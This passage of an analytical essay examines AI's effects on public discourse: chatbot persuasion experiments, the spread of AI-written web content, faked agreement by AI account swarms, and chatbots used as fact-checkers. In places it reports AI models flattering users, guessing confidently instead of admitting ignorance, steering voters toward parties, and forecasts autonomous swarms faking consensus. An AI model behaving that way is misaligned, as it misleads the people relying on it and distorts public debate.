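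Simon and Altay accept that mass persuasion sometimes succeeds quickly. When Queen Elizabeth II died in 2022, nearly everyone believed it within a day because trusted sources all reported it. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and only 7% used it for that. They expect trust to grow as the models become more accurate and more people use them, in which case part of their reassurance will no longer hold.

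This resistance, like the vigilance Mercier describes, keeps out truths as well as falsehoods. Simon and Altay note that people are on average good at telling false news from true, but err by doubting true news too much. Kalla's result therefore suggests that AI built into everyday tools will do little either to mislead people about policy or to correct them.

### The dispute over laboratory and real-world effects

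The people who run the laboratory experiments and the people who doubt their importance agree that reaching people is hard. Rand, whose chatbots swayed voters before the elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them first, which is a high bar. He still expects them to become an increasingly important part of campaigning. Simon writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is the hard part.

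Tadepalli goes further and flatly denies that success in studies carries over to the real world. Experiments guarantee attention, and Tadepalli adds that people willing to take part probably don't hold their views very firmly, and that they trust the chatbot by default. This explanation is reasonable, although the likely Trump and Harris voters in Rand's experiment did have a preference to defend. The flat denial is too strong, because most of the evidence for it comes from settings where nobody measured the effect.

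Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include deception, building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies, as well as winning arguments. By that definition, Linch tentatively places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional such as a salesperson or diplomat. Experiments suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. Linch also stresses that researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or computer security. Academic studies lag behind the newest models, and practical and ethical limits stop researchers from finding out how persuasive a model could be if someone pushed it to its limits.

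The small visible impact of AI persuasion is weak evidence that AI has only a modest ability to persuade if few competent operators have tried to use it. The midterms made this evidence stronger for ads, since campaigns clearly used AI to make them, but not for long conversations with voters, which hardly took place.

Others worry about influence that people don't notice. *How Far Did They Go?* notes that people consistently struggle to recognise text written by AI, so voters can't report AI persuasion they haven't recognised. A commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), suggests that small effects could give platforms great power if AI becomes the only way people reach search, shopping and political information, though it adds that people have usually overestimated the effects of new media.

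Close elections give some reason for the worry. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 people switching from Bush to Al Gore would have reversed the result. No experiment has shown that AI persuasion is too weak to move 269 people. But in a race that close, a rainstorm, a badly designed ballot or AI persuasion by the other side could also decide the result. A tiny effect could therefore matter on rare occasions, but that is no reason to think AI would push those elections in one direction more often than the other.

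### What evidence would change these views

A randomised trial of a real campaign would do most to change the minds of Simon, Altay and Tadepalli. A campaign could have its best conversational AI contact 100,000 unpaid voters chosen at random from a list, and leave another 100,000 alone. If support for a candidate or policy were two points higher in the first group than in the second a month later, counting everyone who never replied, the claim that laboratory effects vanish outside the laboratory would be wrong. A repeat of Kalla's experiment could also change their minds if covert arguments proved powerful on a subject that users raise every day. So could a change in a popular chatbot's political slant, if its regular users' opinions then moved away from those of similar people who used a rival chatbot.

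Linch would need better measurement to change the estimate. The estimate should rise if, over several months, AI agents matched experienced professionals at raising money, closing sales or recruiting volunteers, with the people they contacted free to hang up. It should fall if the newest models still did worse than ordinary professionals at the same tasks, even with skilled people working to get the best results from the models.

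People who fear undetected influence need to say what evidence would show it isn't happening, because otherwise no result could count against them. Precise null results from covert experiments on many topics, including common ones, should reassure them. So should the internal records of an exposed operation, if they showed that thousands of conversations had changed hardly anyone's mind. Kalla's experiment is one piece of such evidence and should make them somewhat less worried.

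The argument from close elections is the hardest to test because the effects that matter are small. Researchers would need about 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point in an evenly divided vote, and nearly a million in each group for a shift of 0.2 points. The advertising experiment with 754 ads per voter shows that a study on that scale is possible, but nobody has run one with a chatbot.

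## How mass-produced content can harm discourse without persuading anyone

Even if AI never persuades enough people to decide a close election, cheap AI content could make it harder for the public to find and correct mistakes. Suppose a company generates 1,000 articles about home repairs for $10 and earns $20 from the ads beside them. If 5,000 people each spend half a minute on an article before giving up, the company makes a $10 profit and the visitors lose about 42 hours in total, even though none of them has come to believe anything false. A plumber who wrote an accurate guide also loses readers.

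Brazeal calls this kind of damage "idea-pollution". It is an externality because the harm falls on the visitors, who waste their time, and on the plumber, who loses readers, rather than on the company. Besides crowding out better material, mass-produced content can make effort useless as a sign of sincerity, create a false appearance of agreement, and lead people to distrust true claims. Some of these harms involve mistaken beliefs, such as about how many neighbours agree with something, but none requires anyone to accept the message itself.

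### How much there is and how much people see

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages on the crawlable web in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of more than 5 million pages, dating back to 2019, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and is corrected for errors in the AI-detection software. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

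Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship in only 10% of English-language pages from the same archive. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues, for pages entirely in English, is 33%. Bestvater's team did not correct for AI text that the detector missed, but that explains little of the gap. If the detector misses about a quarter of AI text, the true figure would be about 14%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how much AI editing counts as AI authorship and which pages each team left out. Neither figure measures harm, since both could include harmless pages, such as a pizza restaurant's website that the owner had a chatbot tidy up.

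AI text is more common among new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found signs of AI text in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, although Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

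AI text is less common on the best-known sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The figure was about 6% for American government and university addresses and almost 30% for .com addresses.

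A page does little damage if nobody opens it, so it matters what people see. Pangram, which sells AI detection, asked users of its browser extension to share scan results for the posts they scrolled past. EMARKETER's *LinkedIn’s AI content boom makes original brand expertise more valuable than ever* reports that 13.8% of about a million posts were entirely AI-written. The table shows the percentages by site and length for April to June 2026, as published by The Decoder.

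| Site | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30 | 41 |
| Medium | 28 | 31 |
| X | 9 | 29 |
| Reddit | 3 | 13 |
| Substack | 12 | 10 |

People on Reddit mostly argue in the replies, and humans wrote 98% of those. According to PPC Land, Pangram ignored posts under 50 words and counted each remaining post once, no matter how many users saw it. The figures therefore describe the mix of posts that people come across, which may differ from the mix they spend time reading.

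In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues that people without an AI detector probably see even more AI writing than those who install one, because those who install one are trying to avoid it. He may be right, but people whose feeds were already full of AI writing also had the most reason to install a detector.

Some AI content reaches large audiences. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examines social media posts that researchers found through keyword searches. The deepfakes among them (realistic AI fakes of people or events) had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. The average was 50 times the median because a few posts got most of the views. Since the researchers searched for such posts, we can't use these figures to estimate how much of an ordinary person's viewing consists of deepfakes.

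### Crowding out good material

Suppose there are 100 good articles on a subject and a reader has time for 20. If 300 worthless articles appear and she can't tell them apart before reading, only about 5 of her 20 will be good. A search engine that removes 90% of the worthless articles, along with 10% of the good ones by mistake, raises that to 15. She is still worse off than at the start, and ten good writers have lost the readers the search engine would have sent them.

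Search engines seem to keep much AI content away from readers. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) cites estimates by the marketing firm Graphite that AI writes about half of new articles, a share that has barely changed since January 2025, but that people wrote 86% of the articles in Google Search. Part of the difference may arise because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite also notes that it did not compare traffic to human and AI articles.

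*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites whose text was mostly machine-written. These made up 20.9% of the sites sampled from Common Crawl for the first seven months of 2026, but only 13.6% of sites in Bing's results for how-to searches in 2025. The number of such sites was growing, so Bing may have filtered out fewer than the comparison suggests. About two-thirds of the searches still returned at least one such site in the top 20 results.

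AI writing might also reduce variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, and much more cheerful in tone. But the absolute difference in similarity was small. On a scale where identical texts would score 1, the AI sites averaged 0.07 and the others 0.05, so both groups were still extremely varied.

Researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's new websites and the rate of factual errors. This is reassuring about the websites, but it doesn't refute McAdams's prediction that people's knowledge becomes less accurate as they produce more ideas. His model concerns what people come to believe, which depends on what they find and remember as well as on the average accuracy of what is online.

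### When a letter stops showing that someone cares

Writing to a legislator used to take enough effort that few people did it unless they cared about the issue. A letter was therefore evidence about its sender, even if its arguments were poor. We can measure that evidence by how much it changes the odds that the sender cares:

odds after a letter = odds before × (share of people who care who write ÷ share of other people who write)

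Suppose 1 constituent in 100 cares deeply about a proposed fishing ban. If 10% of those who care write a letter and only 0.1% of the others do, those who care are 100 times as likely to write, and they send about half the letters. Now suppose an app drafts and sends a letter at the press of a button, and the shares rise to 20% and 10%. Those who care are then only twice as likely to write, and they send about 2% of the letters.

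In a district of 100,000 people, the legislator would have received 199 letters before the app, 100 of them from people who cared. With the app, she receives 10,100 letters, including 200 from people who care. Twice as many people who care have written to her, but she is much less likely to notice their letters among the rest.

Counting letters doesn't help her much either. Before the app, if five times as many people had cared about the ban, the number of letters she received would have tripled to 595. With the app, it would rise by 4%, to 10,500. She has lost a way of finding out what her constituents want, even though nobody has lied to her or changed her mind about fishing.

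Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a similar change in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects and write a proposal for each one. Before language models became popular, a much better tailored proposal raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the asking price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who put more effort into their proposals were more likely to finish the job successfully. Once AI writing became common, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted success.

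In April 2023 the same website gave some workers a tool that wrote applications for them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between a well-tailored application and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the launch. It also fell for applications written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so a worker who spent an hour on an application lost much of the benefit once others could produce a similar one with a click. This is a fairly pure case of idea-pollution, since the workers who used the tool didn't bear the harm to everyone else's applications.

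Employers adapted by giving more weight to workers' reputations on the website, which probably favours established workers over newcomers. Reputation may be a poor substitute for written applications, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. When they simulated a market in which written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

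Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of workers employers hired or jobs completed, though they call this result preliminary. A market can fill as many jobs as before with less suitable workers, so the findings don't contradict each other. But if the damage had been as severe as in the simulation, we might have expected more unfinished jobs.

A legislator could adapt in a similar way, by paying more attention to phone calls, visits and organisations she already knows. That would favour established groups and people with free time. But the app would help constituents who care a great deal but write badly or in a second language, including some who would not have written without it. Their letters are a gain if she has some other way of telling that they care.

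### Counterfeit agreement

People reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Suppose residents are 1.5 times as likely to complain about the taste of their water when it is contaminated as when it is safe. Ten independent complaints then multiply the odds of contamination by about 58. If one person posted all ten from different accounts, together they multiply the odds by no more than 1.5, the same as a single complaint.

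Fake accounts claiming that a town's water is unsafe can do damage even if nobody believes the claim. Residents who aren't worried may conclude that everyone else is and keep quiet, and the council may spend money on the problem because it thinks voters want it to.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could fake agreement much more convincingly than older automated accounts, which tend to be easy to spot because they post the same text at the same time. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Such accounts could join many communities and make it look as if people who otherwise disagree share a view on one issue.

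Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. They do point to AI fakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe a pro-Russian network called Pravda, which published copies of the same articles on hundreds of web addresses with few human visitors. The apparent aim was to get AI companies to collect the articles as training material for chatbots. These examples show that propagandists use AI and try to influence it, but none is a swarm.

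*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, classifies such operations by how autonomously the AI acts. At one level, people direct accounts that have different identities but spread a common message. At the highest level, AI agents revise their own intermediate goals and divide tasks among themselves. The Zurich researchers' Reddit accounts had invented identities, and the fake accounts that argued for selling Nvidia chips to China had a common message. Neither case shows a group of AI agents running a campaign on its own.

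The components of a swarm exist, so the forecast is technically plausible, but a swarm would still need an audience. In Russia's human-run Twitter campaign of 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI will remove the limits of cost and speed that held such campaigns back, but that won't necessarily help the accounts reach the other 99% of users.

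Counter-speech is a poor remedy for faked agreement. A refutation can show residents that the water is safe, but they can't learn from it how many of their neighbours are worried. Schroeder and colleagues add that honest groups won't impersonate people, and that platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage. If honest groups did invent ten worried or contented neighbours of their own, residents would know even less about what real people think.

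Automated activity can distort signs of popularity even when nobody intends to deceive. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other businesses, found in April that AI systems were generating more traffic than people. A million visits to an article are therefore weaker evidence of human interest than they used to be.

### The cost of doubting everything

Someone caught on a genuine recording can now claim that AI made it. Researchers call the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake the liar's dividend. A mayor who denies a real recording of himself taking a bribe will struggle to be believed if 1 in 100 such recordings is fake, but if 30 in 100 are fake, his supporters have a respectable reason to withhold judgement. On Williams's account, committed supporters want exactly that kind of reason, and fakes made by other people let the mayor offer them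 one.

Dolezal and colleagues raise the liar's dividend as a possible danger but did not test it. It makes sense that liars could gain by dismissing real evidence as fake, but we can't infer from this how often the excuse works. A mayor who tries it, for example, may also have to explain away a witness and a bank transfer.

The same suspicion can harm honest people. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the question was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

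AI detectors vary widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI writing. On web pages from before 2022, when AI could have written very little of the text, one freely available detector flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. A commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from that period. People who rely on a bad detector, or on their own sense of what AI writing sounds like, may falsely accuse many writers of using AI.

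General suspicion also harms the person who feels it. Suppose 95 of every 100 items someone reads are true, and she becomes 10 percentage points less likely to believe each one. For every 100 items, she loses an average of 9.5 true beliefs and avoids only 0.5 false ones. That would be worthwhile only if a false belief did more than 19 times as much harm as a true one did good. This may be true of a message asking for her bank password, but it is hardly true of most news.

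Selective doubt is much better than general suspicion. If she became 50 percentage points less likely to believe the false items and only 2 points less likely to believe the true ones, she would on average lose 1.9 true beliefs and avoid 2.5 false ones. General suspicion also does nothing to reward accuracy, just as buyers who distrust all used cars in Akerlof's model do nothing to reward the sellers of good ones.

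Some evidence suggests that people's fears about AI content are exaggerated. Most of the Americans Dolezal and colleagues surveyed thought they were seeing more factual errors online as AI content spread, but the researchers found no significant increase in errors on new websites. People who rarely used AI were the most likely to believe it was harming the web. The survey didn't measure whether any of them had stopped believing true claims, so it shows that the conditions for excessive suspicion exist but not how much harm such suspicion has done.

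### Whether filters and reputations can absorb the flood

An optimist can reply that people have coped with floods of cheap content before. When printing became cheap, readers learned to check who had published a pamphlet. When spam threatened to make email unusable, email companies built filters. The optimist can point out that people are adapting in similar ways now, since AI sites have a lower share of search results and employers have turned to reputations. Reddit deletes AI posts and bans accounts that spam, and 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* describes a new way for LinkedIn users to report low-quality AI content, or "slop".

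*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* supports part of this reply, since it predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing media habits. If people keep reading the same few sources, most AI content will go unread and crowd out little. But legislators have to accept letters from strangers, and employers have to consider applications from people they have never heard of. AI-written text can make those letters and applications less informative even if nobody's reading habits change.

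The comparison with spam also offers only limited reassurance. Email companies gain nothing when spam reaches their customers, who usually recognise it, but social media companies make money from attention, whoever or whatever attracts it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) points out that the major platforms pay people for popular videos and posts while developing AI tools for making them. TikTok's payment programme, for instance, requires at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. YouTube's chief executive has called managing AI slop a priority for 2026, but recommendation systems still tend to respond to a like or a share by recommending more similar content.

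Platforms have some reason to act, because they would lose money if users left in disgust. Schroeder and colleagues expect them to keep fake activity at a level users will tolerate rather than eliminate it. Judging by LinkedIn's figures, users will probably tolerate quite a lot.

Reputation is an effective check on publishers that need their readers to come back. A study by He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites were less likely than other sites to offer subscriptions or otherwise try to keep visitors, and seemed to make their money from single visits. Many had the same owner. If readers learn to avoid one of these sites, its owner can start another for almost nothing.

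Relying on reputation also disadvantages unknown speakers. If readers protect themselves by trusting only names they know, a tenants' group that has discovered something true about its building will struggle to be heard, even though AI has made its leaflet easier to write. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that attention may shift to celebrities and political elites, though they also see a possible benefit if readers return to professional journalism.

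We can't predict from earlier floods of content how long people will take to adapt this time or who will bear the burden. Employers on Freelancer.com began adapting within a month, and experienced employers adjusted more than inexperienced ones. They were spending their own money, knew what applications used to look like, and would soon find out whether the person they hired could do the job. Someone reading about tariffs on social media has none of these advantages, so we should expect people to adapt more slowly in politics than in hiring.

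## AI as a checker and adviser for the people who consume ideas

Someone who reads a claim about tariffs on social media can paste it into a chatbot and get an answer in seconds. Optimists about AI and the marketplace of ideas can therefore argue that AI makes claims easier to check as well as easier to produce. Suppose a reader values her time at 20 cents a minute, and being right about the claim is worth ten cents to her, mostly because she doesn't want to embarrass herself in front of friends. Searching official statistics for 20 minutes would take $4 worth of her time, so she doesn't bother. Asking a chatbot takes 15 seconds, or five cents' worth, so she might do that.

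Making claims easier to check could also help people who never check anything. Exaggeration stops benefiting a campaign once enough listeners discover it and leave. If chatbots help that many listeners discover it, the campaign has a reason to be accurate with everybody.

### Idea-rating agents

People have always relied on others to do most of their checking. Newspapers, teachers, doctors and Brazeal's other idea-rating agents save people the work of judging ideas themselves, much as a credit-rating agency saves investors from studying a company's accounts.

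Such agents can fail through error or because their interests conflict with those of the people relying on them. The physicians who bled their patients were sincerely mistaken. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities while taking payment from the banks that sold them. Better training would help correct an agent's errors, but it might only make an agent with conflicting interests more convincing.

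Chatbots are a new kind of idea-rating agent. They respond to whatever a user asks, usually in private, and their verdicts can depend on how the user words the question. A newspaper, by contrast, chooses which claims to examine and prints the same verdict for every reader, so its rivals can see and attack it. A single chatbot may also advise hundreds of millions of people on subjects as different as medicine and housing policy, which no newspaper or doctor could do.

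### What people learn by asking

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested chatbots on 2,858 people in Britain. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of those topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. On the topics they researched, people came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time.

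Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found a similar result in two national samples of Americans, who researched crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but only about as much as people who used Google. These results are reassuring about chatbots but only modestly support the optimists, because free search engines have been available for decades and people still believe false claims that are easy to check.

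*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports an experiment with 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. Each person answered questions about one of three ballot measures, using either the official voter guide or a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide. On questions that required reading beyond the guide's opening, the chatbot group's accuracy was 18% higher. The chatbot group was also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. But when both groups took a similar quiz without help a week later, their scores were no different.

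*BallotBot* also provides some evidence about why voters know so little. Chatbot users spent 80% longer researching an aspect of the measure they had said mattered to their vote, and were 73% more likely to explore other measures. This fits Downs's theory that people stay uninformed because learning takes effort, and is harder to explain if people stay uninformed because they prefer their existing beliefs. However, the users were taking part in a study and might not have opened the chatbot outside it.

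### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Users of the social network X can reply to a post to ask Grok, the site's chatbot, whether the post is true. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Of the posts Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. If those ratings are right, about half of these posts, which people had doubted enough to ask about, were accurate.

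That makes Grok useful in a way most fact-checking isn't. People tend to doubt true news too much, yet fact-checkers concentrate on falsehoods. Community Notes, the system in which X's users write and rate short notes about misleading posts, cannot display a note confirming that a post is accurate. Only 3.3% of the posts people asked Grok about displayed a note of any kind.

It is less clear how often Grok is right. Wack and Warren cite a comparison across 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, so by this measure Grok did about as well as they did, but agreement is a weak test of accuracy when the experts disagree so often. Only 30% of Grok's answers in the 2026 sample named a source or gave a link. The rest gave verdicts that users had to take on trust, which by Blocher's standard is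 a poor basis for knowledge even when the verdict is correct.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions depended on their political party.

AI fact-checking still depends on people who investigate claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models relying on memory scored only 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure of accuracy across PolitiFact's categories. Extra reasoning barely helped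 and web search wasn't enough, but the models did much better when given good evidence that someone else had selected. This suggests that AI has made it much easier to look up a finished investigation than to carry one out.

### Wording that opponents can accept

AI can also help people who disagree to find statements they can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system picked the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised the statement and the system revised it. Across experiments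 with more than 5,700 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

An earlier experiment, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), gave people suggestions for rewording their messages during political arguments. The quality of the conversations improved, although people were free to ignore the suggestions.

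A group can agree on something false. Later work has applied similar methods to factual disputes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes "Supernotes". To produce them, a model reads all the notes people have proposed for a post, writes new versions and predicts how a varied jury would rate them. Raters found the top-scoring versions more helpful than the best human-written notes.

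Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, later tested AI notes on X itself, which displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. They ran an AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes more helpful on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. But X displayed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI's notes usually arrived later and attracted fewer ratings, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it.

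AI writers have since become a large part of the system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers. Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, and a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise AI caused. But in June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI, though people still decide which notes appear.

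### Wrong answers and confident guesses

Chatbots have made many mistakes about elections. Before the 2024 US election, Proof News tested models for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, and experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer was that Californians could vote by text message. Just before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were recommending candidates. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, the research group Demos found misinformation in 34% of AI answers about three Scottish constituencies, including invented scandals and a false claim that voters needed ID.

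The error rate depends heavily on what the testers count. The company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. An answer with one wrong detail can still leave a voter better informed than before.

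NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) looked only at whether answers got the central facts right. Researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also left a falsehood unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. The test was small, but the comparison with search matters because voters have to get their information somewhere. Yamil Velez, a political scientist quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), would have recommended an internet search over AI a year earlier, but thinks the tools are becoming more accurate.

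A chatbot does less harm if it declines to answer when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance when they couldn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The model with a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers, and the model with a rate of 4% would give about two. Users can't easily tell which answers are guesses, so guessing makes the correct answers less trustworthy too.

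These differences show that companies can build models that guess much less. Whether they will depends partly on customers, who may prefer a chatbot that always has an answer. Like Akerlof's car buyers, these customers have trouble judging the quality of what they are buying, because they notice a refusal immediately but may never discover that a confident answer was wrong.

### Flattery, slant and pressure from governments

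A chatbot can also serve its users badly by telling them what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. The company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback. A commercial product can have the same problem as the market for adherents, because a model trained on users' approval will learn to agree with them if they approve of agreement.

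But flattery doesn't always mislead people about facts. In a second trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to support users' existing beliefs, or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction detectably changed how accurate people's beliefs became. That seems odd given how well GPT-4o changed opinions in other experiments. Perhaps people who are looking something up ask for specific facts, which leaves the model less room to argue. Months of flattery could also have quite different effects from one short session.

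Political slant is harder to measure because there is often no agreed neutral answer. Forum AI judged that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts in a left-leaning way and Grok in a right-leaning one, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. In Luettgau's main trial, people who researched the four topics moved toward progressive views, and they moved just as far with a search engine as with a chatbot. A shift in users' opinions therefore doesn't by itself show that a chatbot is biased. Telling people how to vote is more clearly a problem. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when users ask for voting advice.

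Governments can influence models directly or through the text they are trained on. The free speech advocates Mattox and Krosse note in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry* that China requires AI to conform to "socialist core values". When someone asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, it replied that a yes or no might not fit the official narrative. NPR describes a study in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls so much of what is written in Chinese. This influence also affects models made by companies the Chinese government doesn't control.

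Mattox and Krosse conclude that competition between models will serve truth better than government control. The Chinese example supports them, because only a model outside the censor's reach can correct the censor. They also argue that US policy mostly avoids dictating what models may say. But President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) directed agencies to buy only models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and neutrality. Because the government is a large customer, this can put pressure on AI companies without censoring them.

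### Who asks, and how they ask

Making claims easier to check helps only people who want to check them. Just after the 2024 British election, Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 adults and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their vote. AI use has grown since then. About four in ten American adults now use chatbots to search for information of some kind, according to the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*.

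Checking claims is a small part of what people do with these tools. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 were attempts to verify something. About 77% of users called on Grok only once. Its answers usually reached few people besides the person who had asked, so its public replies do less to inform bystanders than they might seem to. Some requests aren't sincere, either. In the 2026 sample, Wack and Warren classed 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users called on Grok to mock whoever wrote the post.

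People mostly bring chatbots practical tasks when they discuss politics with them. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking for information, writing and handling documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations. Someone who wants help with a benefits form isn't testing her opinions, though she may learn how the policy works and will soon find out if the advice was wrong.

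People who already use AI often may also gain the most. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) reports a trial of a chatbot that helps people compare political parties. Daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge than people who rarely or never used one. Participants estimated their own learning, however, and those enthusiastic about AI may have overestimated theirs.

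The accuracy of a chatbot's answer also depends on how the question is worded. In February 2026, researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's news. Many of the chatbots scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions, but they did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. A voter who asks "Did the mayor take a bribe?" may therefore get a better answer than one who asks why he took it. People who already believe a falsehood are the most likely to build it into their question.

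Chatbots can give wrong answers even to neutrally worded questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about current claims and found multiple errors, especially about breaking news. When news is breaking, there may be no published correction for a chatbot to look up.

### When a few firms advise almost everyone

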